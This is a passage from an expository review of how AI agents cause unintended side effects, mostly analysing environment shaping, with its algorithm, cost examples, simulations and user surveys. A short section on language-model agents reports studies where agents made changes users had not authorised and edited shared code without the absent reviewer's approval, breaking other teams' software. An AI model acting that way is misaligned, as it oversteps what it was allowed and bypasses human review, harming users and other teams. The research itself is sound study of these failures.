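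Anand and Saisubramanian, however, dropped the ranking of objectives. Their agent adds the task reward and the side-effect penalty with equal weights, so nothing limits how much task performance it may lose. The average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36.1 to 49.2 in the navigation problem and from 36.0 to 63.0 in the vase problem, above the oracle's 54.5. They describe the effect on the task as not substantial, but both increases would exceed a slack of 15%.

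Most of the feedback in these tests was still simulated and accurate, but one problem, an Atari game, used recordings of human play and eye movements. The journal version, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, 2025), adds a study in which people gave feedback to a physical robot. Anand and colleagues report that the results support the method's practicality and that its choice of questions suited the users and sped up learning.

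### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models, which use software to carry out written requests, also do unwanted things while completing a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and found changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. On ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward an email when two have the same subject, the figure was 38.8%, although the models were told to ask when a request was unclear. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied agents that do each other favours by editing shared code while the reviewer who should approve the edits is unavailable. On trap tasks, where the obvious edit breaks an absent team's software but a safe edit exists, 43.9% of favours did harm. A penalty for harm reduced this to 24.1%, and feedback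 identifying the edits that had broken something reduced it to 20.7%. Agents that received this feedback did more favours, though, so the published rates imply that harmful favours occurred on 17% to 18% of tasks with either measure, compared with 34% before. Choudhury and colleagues ran this test on only one model. They cite the 2020 side-effects paper as background and credit the idea of a penalty to the 2024 work on teams of robots, while *Task Success Is Not Enough* cites neither. The penalty that Choudhury and colleagues used was a deduction from the agents' score, accompanied by repeated feedback about harm, so their test did not examine whether an agent can learn a penalty function from people.

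## Changing the environment instead of the agent

A household can also protect its rug by covering it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, proposed making small changes to an agent's surroundings so that its ordinary behaviour does less harm. The robot still takes the quickest route, but a protective sheet now lies between the box and the rug. Amazon has made similar changes to its warehouses, but to improve its robots' performance rather than to reduce side effects. It changed the layout, covered skylights to reduce glare and repositioned air-conditioning units.

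A sheet over the carpet protects it whether or not the robot notices the sheet, so shaping is the better remedy when the agent's model lacks the features needed to learn from feedback. Shaping can also deal with harm that the robot can't avoid in the room as it is, since the owner can cover even a wall-to-wall carpet. Because shaping leaves the agent's model unchanged, nobody has to suspend a working system to revise and retest it. Shaping does require the user to have control over the surroundings, which a passenger in a car, unlike the owner of a living room, does not have.

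### How the actor and the designer work together

The method involves an *actor*, the agent that does the task, and a *designer*, usually the user, who changes the surroundings. They share a description of the environment, such as a map, and the designer has a list of possible changes with their costs. There are two limits. The slack δ_A is the most task performance that the actor may lose because of a change, and δ_D is the most harm that the designer will tolerate. The procedure is a loop:

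1. The actor plans for its task alone and gives the designer a few sample trajectories from start to goal.
2. The designer infers the actor's policy by noting which action it took in each state, and estimates the penalty for side effects.
3. If the penalty is above δ_D, the designer picks the change with the highest utility, on the assumption that the actor's policy will stay the same.
4. The actor replans in the changed environment and provides new trajectories. If it can no longer complete its task within the slack, the designer drops the change.
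5. The designer estimates the penalty again and keeps the change only if the penalty is lower than in every environment tried so far. The loop then continues with the changes that remain.

The utility of a change ω is the reduction in penalty minus the cost:

U(ω) = R_N(π, E) − R_N(π, Ψ(E, ω)) − C(E, ω)

Here E is the current environment, Ψ(E, ω) is the environment after the change, R_N is the penalty for following policy π in the changed environment, and C is the cost of the change. The loop stops when the penalty is within δ_D, when the designer has tried every change, or when the best option is to change nothing.

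The actor has no information about side effects, so it never uses its slack to avoid them. The slack only limits how much a change to the environment may slow the actor down. This limit applies to the whole journey from the start state, which avoids the problems that the per-step rule causes in the feedback method.

The costs from the box-pushing experiments illustrate the calculation. Suppose a rug covers four cells, all on the robot's route, and the penalty is 5 for each cell the robot crosses, or 20 in total. A protective sheet costs 0.2 per cell, so its utility is 20 − 0.8 = 19.2. Removing the rug costs 0.4 per cell, so its utility is 20 − 1.6 = 18.4. The designer therefore picks the sheet. The robot replans and takes the same route, the penalty falls to zero, and the loop stops after one trial.

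With the same costs, pushing the box straight across a fully carpeted room of 15 × 15 cells incurs a penalty of 75. Covering all 225 cells costs 45, for a utility of 30, while removing the carpet costs 90, for a utility of −15. If the robot makes the journey ten times, the designer can spread the cost over those runs, and removal becomes worthwhile too.

Subtracting the cost of a sheet from a penalty for dirt requires a common unit, which the papers assume exists. The user therefore has to convert one into the other, and Saisubramanian and colleagues wanted to avoid that kind of conversion when they ranked the agent's objectives.

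The published algorithm can also choose a change that isn't worth its cost when the actor changes its route. Suppose a speed limit costs 5 and is expected to remove a penalty of 20, but the car replans along another road, where the penalty is 19. The algorithm still records this as the best environment so far, because at that point it compares only penalties. If no other change is worth its cost, the designer incurs a cost of 5 to reduce the penalty by 1. The algorithm also tests every change on the original environment, so it never combines two of them. If the robot dirties a rug and knocks over a vase, the designer has to list "cover the rug and move the vase" as a single change for the algorithm to consider doing both.

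The actor must replan in every trial, which can be slow if its model is large. In the budgeted version, the designer tests at most b changes. Before the first trial, the algorithm compares the changes in pairs. When two would produce similar environments, it removes the more expensive one, until b changes are left. The experiments measure similarity by Jaccard distance, which depends on how much two sets overlap. But changes that produce similar environments may prevent different amounts of harm. Filling a pothole on a busy road and filling one on a side street produce nearly the same map, and the algorithm could discard the more useful repair because it costs slightly more.

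### What the method guarantees

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a change *admissible* if the actor can still complete its task within the slack and the harm does not increase. For example, covering half of the rug cells on the robot's route is admissible. An admissible change is *proper* if it also brings the harm within the designer's tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the sheet has to cover every rug cell on the route. A *robust* change keeps the harm within the tolerance for every policy that the slack allows. Removing the rug is robust, but moving it elsewhere in the room may not be, because a slightly longer route could cross it there.

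A *policy-preserving* change leaves the actor's policy as it was. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that a change has this property if it affects only features on which the policy doesn't depend. A robot that plans using only its position and whether it is pushing the box will take the same route with or without a rug, but blocking access to the rug would force it to take a new one. When a change preserves the policy, the designer is right to assume that the policy is fixed, and the actor performs its task no worse than before.

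A poor state representation is therefore an advantage here, although it prevents the agent from learning from feedback. When the agent records fewer features, more changes to the environment leave its policy unchanged. However, the designer can't easily tell in advance which changes will do so, because that depends on the agent's model. For example, a robot whose model includes grip might take a detour to avoid a slippery sheet.

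The algorithm guarantees an admissible result, since at worst it returns the original environment, but the result may not be proper. The list may contain no change that reduces the harm enough, or the only effective change may cost more than the harm it prevents.

Even the guarantee of an admissible result depends on what the designer knows. The 2021 proof assumes that the designer has the actor's exact policy and can test the whole list. The JAIR article repeats the guarantee without this assumption, although it says elsewhere that the designer must be able to predict the policy from trajectories. A few trajectories may not be enough for this. In the box-pushing experiments, each action has a 10% chance of sliding the robot to the right, so five independent samples will miss a slide at a particular step 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If that slide would knock over a vase, the designer may not find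 out, and could accept a change that makes such accidents more likely.

### The simulations

In the box-pushing tests, knocking over a vase and pushing the box over the rug each had a penalty of 5. The designer could choose from 24 changes, such as covering or removing the rug, moving the vase to a corner and blocking access to either. The researchers set both the slack and the tolerance for harm to zero. With at most five trajectories, the designer found a policy-preserving change that avoided the harm, even when it was unavoidable in the original room.

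The budgeted version, limited to three changes, did about as well as the full version and tested half as many changes in most cases. With two sample trajectories, both versions tested only one change. With 5 to 20, the full version tested two and the budgeted version one. With 50 or 100, the full version tested six of the 24 changes and the budgeted version three. More trajectories probably led to more tests because larger samples revealed rare slides that did harm.

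This was an easy test, because every change except blocking access did not affect the robot's policy. The driving problem was harder. A car crossed a 25 × 15 grid with potholes. Driving fast carried a penalty of 2 at a shallow pothole and 5 at a deep one. The designer, a road authority, could fill potholes at a cost of 2 each or lower the speed limit in a zone at a cost of 0.5 per pothole there. The researchers allowed a slack of 25%, since the car could not avoid the harm without slowing down or taking a longer route. The full search avoided all harm after ten trajectories. The budgeted version, which tested four changes, only reduced it.

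When the researchers varied both limits between 0 and 25%, raising the actor's slack reduced the harm most. This makes sense in the driving problem, where a lower speed limit works only if cars are allowed to be late.

The 2021 paper also tests 10 to 300 cars at once, all with the same model but different starting points and destinations. The designer adds up the reduction in penalty over all the cars and subtracts the cost of the change once. Shaping reduced the harm substantially as the number of cars grew. For 300 cars, the full search took about 752 seconds and the budgeted version about 491. Giving each car separate feedback sometimes did about as well when there were few cars, but at 500 items of feedback per car, 300 cars would need 150,000 items.

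Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that a lower speed limit may be best on a quiet road, while filling the potholes helps everyone on a busy one. Their formula does not produce this result at the published costs. If both measures remove the same harm at the same potholes, the speed limit always has the higher utility, however many cars use the road, because it costs a quarter as much. The formula leaves out the drivers' lost time, which only the slack limits, so a speed limit that makes every journey 24% more costly would be allowed.

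Shaping clearly beat feedback in the single-agent tests, but the researchers made the task very hard for the feedback agent. The box-pushing robot did not record the surface or the vase, and the car recorded only its location. The agent also ignored any feedback that would make it exceed its slack. In box-pushing the slack was zero, so the agent could use feedback only if a harmless route was just as quick. Saisubramanian and colleagues give both reasons for the agent's poor results in box-pushing. The comparison confirms that shaping helps where feedback fails, but it does not show which remedy is better for an agent that records the right features and has some slack.

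### Would people do it?

Shaping requires work from the user, so Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people about it. They screened 500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and invited 300 of them, all over 30, to answer questions about a household robot and a self-driving car. They analysed 180 valid responses for each of the two systems.

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
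|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% (water sprayed on the wall) | 87.77% (bumpy ride), 57.22% (hard braking) |
| Trust unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may fall if the side effects don't decrease over time | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Willing to shape | 74.45% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor) |
| Of those willing, would pay for it | 64.39% ($10) | 62.04% ($50) |

The slides from Saisubramanian's 2021 talk describe the same recruitment but report 183 valid responses, as does a paper on user attitudes that she, Roberts and Zilberstein presented at the CHI conference that year. The three accounts probably describe one survey with slightly different exclusions, so they should not count as independent evidence.

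The answers support the focus on lesser harms, since most people would tolerate a mild side effect but many would trust the system less if it never improved. The support for shaping is weaker than it looks, because the pothole sensor detects potholes and limits the car's speed, which changes the car rather than the road. The 92.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that people are willing to change the environment. The sheet is a better example, but only about 48% of all respondents were willing both to use it and to pay $10 for it.

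Agreeing in a survey to change a home also takes less effort than changing it. Bauwens and Fink (2012), in *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?*, gave robot vacuum cleaners to nine households and followed them for six months. Only three households fully adopted the robot, and all three had a suitable home or adapted it. One man spent a Sunday afternoon fixing his Wi-Fi box to the wall and rearranging his living room. None of the other six households did anything similar. The robot tended to release dust when it climbed onto rugs, and one participant chose to keep the nice rug in her living room rather than use the robot.

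People who want to keep their robots will sometimes go much further. For *Interventions and Expectations of Robot Vacuum Cleaner Users Towards Interior Components*, Zengin (2026) interviewed 16 users in Turkey with at least six months' experience. Users lifted chairs onto tables before cleaning, glued carpet fringes out of the way and hired a carpenter to change the legs of a bed. One household broke up a bathroom threshold so that the robot could get in. They made nearly all these changes to help the robot clean, which gave them an immediate benefit. It is less certain that people would do as much to prevent a side effect that most of them say they can tolerate.

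### What the designer has to supply

The user supplies the list of possible changes, and the algorithm can't add to it. In the wall-to-wall carpet example, a strip of sheeting along the robot's route would cost 3 instead of 45, but the designer can choose it only if it is on the list. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein leave it to future work to find useful changes automatically.

Later researchers automated the choice of changes but still relied on a given list of possible ones. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, object that the 2021 method needs too much human intervention. In their example, a person asks a robot to water some plants and expects it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose, splashes the heat lamps and starts a fire. Their planner compares the robot's model with a model of what the person believes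 about the robot, and counts the facts that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot produces. The person's exact plan is unknown, so the planner calculates the smallest and largest possible differences over all pairs of plans. It then searches for the least demanding set of changes, such as removing the hose, that keeps both numbers below chosen limits. If the largest possible difference is zero, the final state will match the one the person expects.

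In Sikes and colleagues' method, nobody has to watch the robot, but someone has to supply or learn the model of the person's beliefs. They also assume that the person's model and the robot's model describe the world with the same set of facts. Their method would therefore not cover a robot whose model doesn't include dirty rugs, which is the case where shaping is most useful.

The 2021 method does not model the designer's skills either, and assumes that the user can carry out everything on the list. One of Zengin's participants was pregnant and couldn't always lift the coffee table that trapped her robot vacuum, so she preferred not to have the robot clean the living room. She also did not want to change her decor to accommodate it.

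A change that helps one robot with one task may cause problems for other robots or in other tasks. Another of Zengin's participants got rid of a thin carpet in the children's room because it bunched up under the vacuum cleaner, and a protective sheet put down for a box-pushing robot could bunch up in the same way. The experiments avoid this problem because each agent repeats the same task, and the cars that share a road are all alike. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that permanent changes could hinder an agent's later tasks or create new side effects, and that even temporary ones could get in the way of other agents. To account for these effects, the designer would need to know how every agent behaves on every task and how much slack each has.
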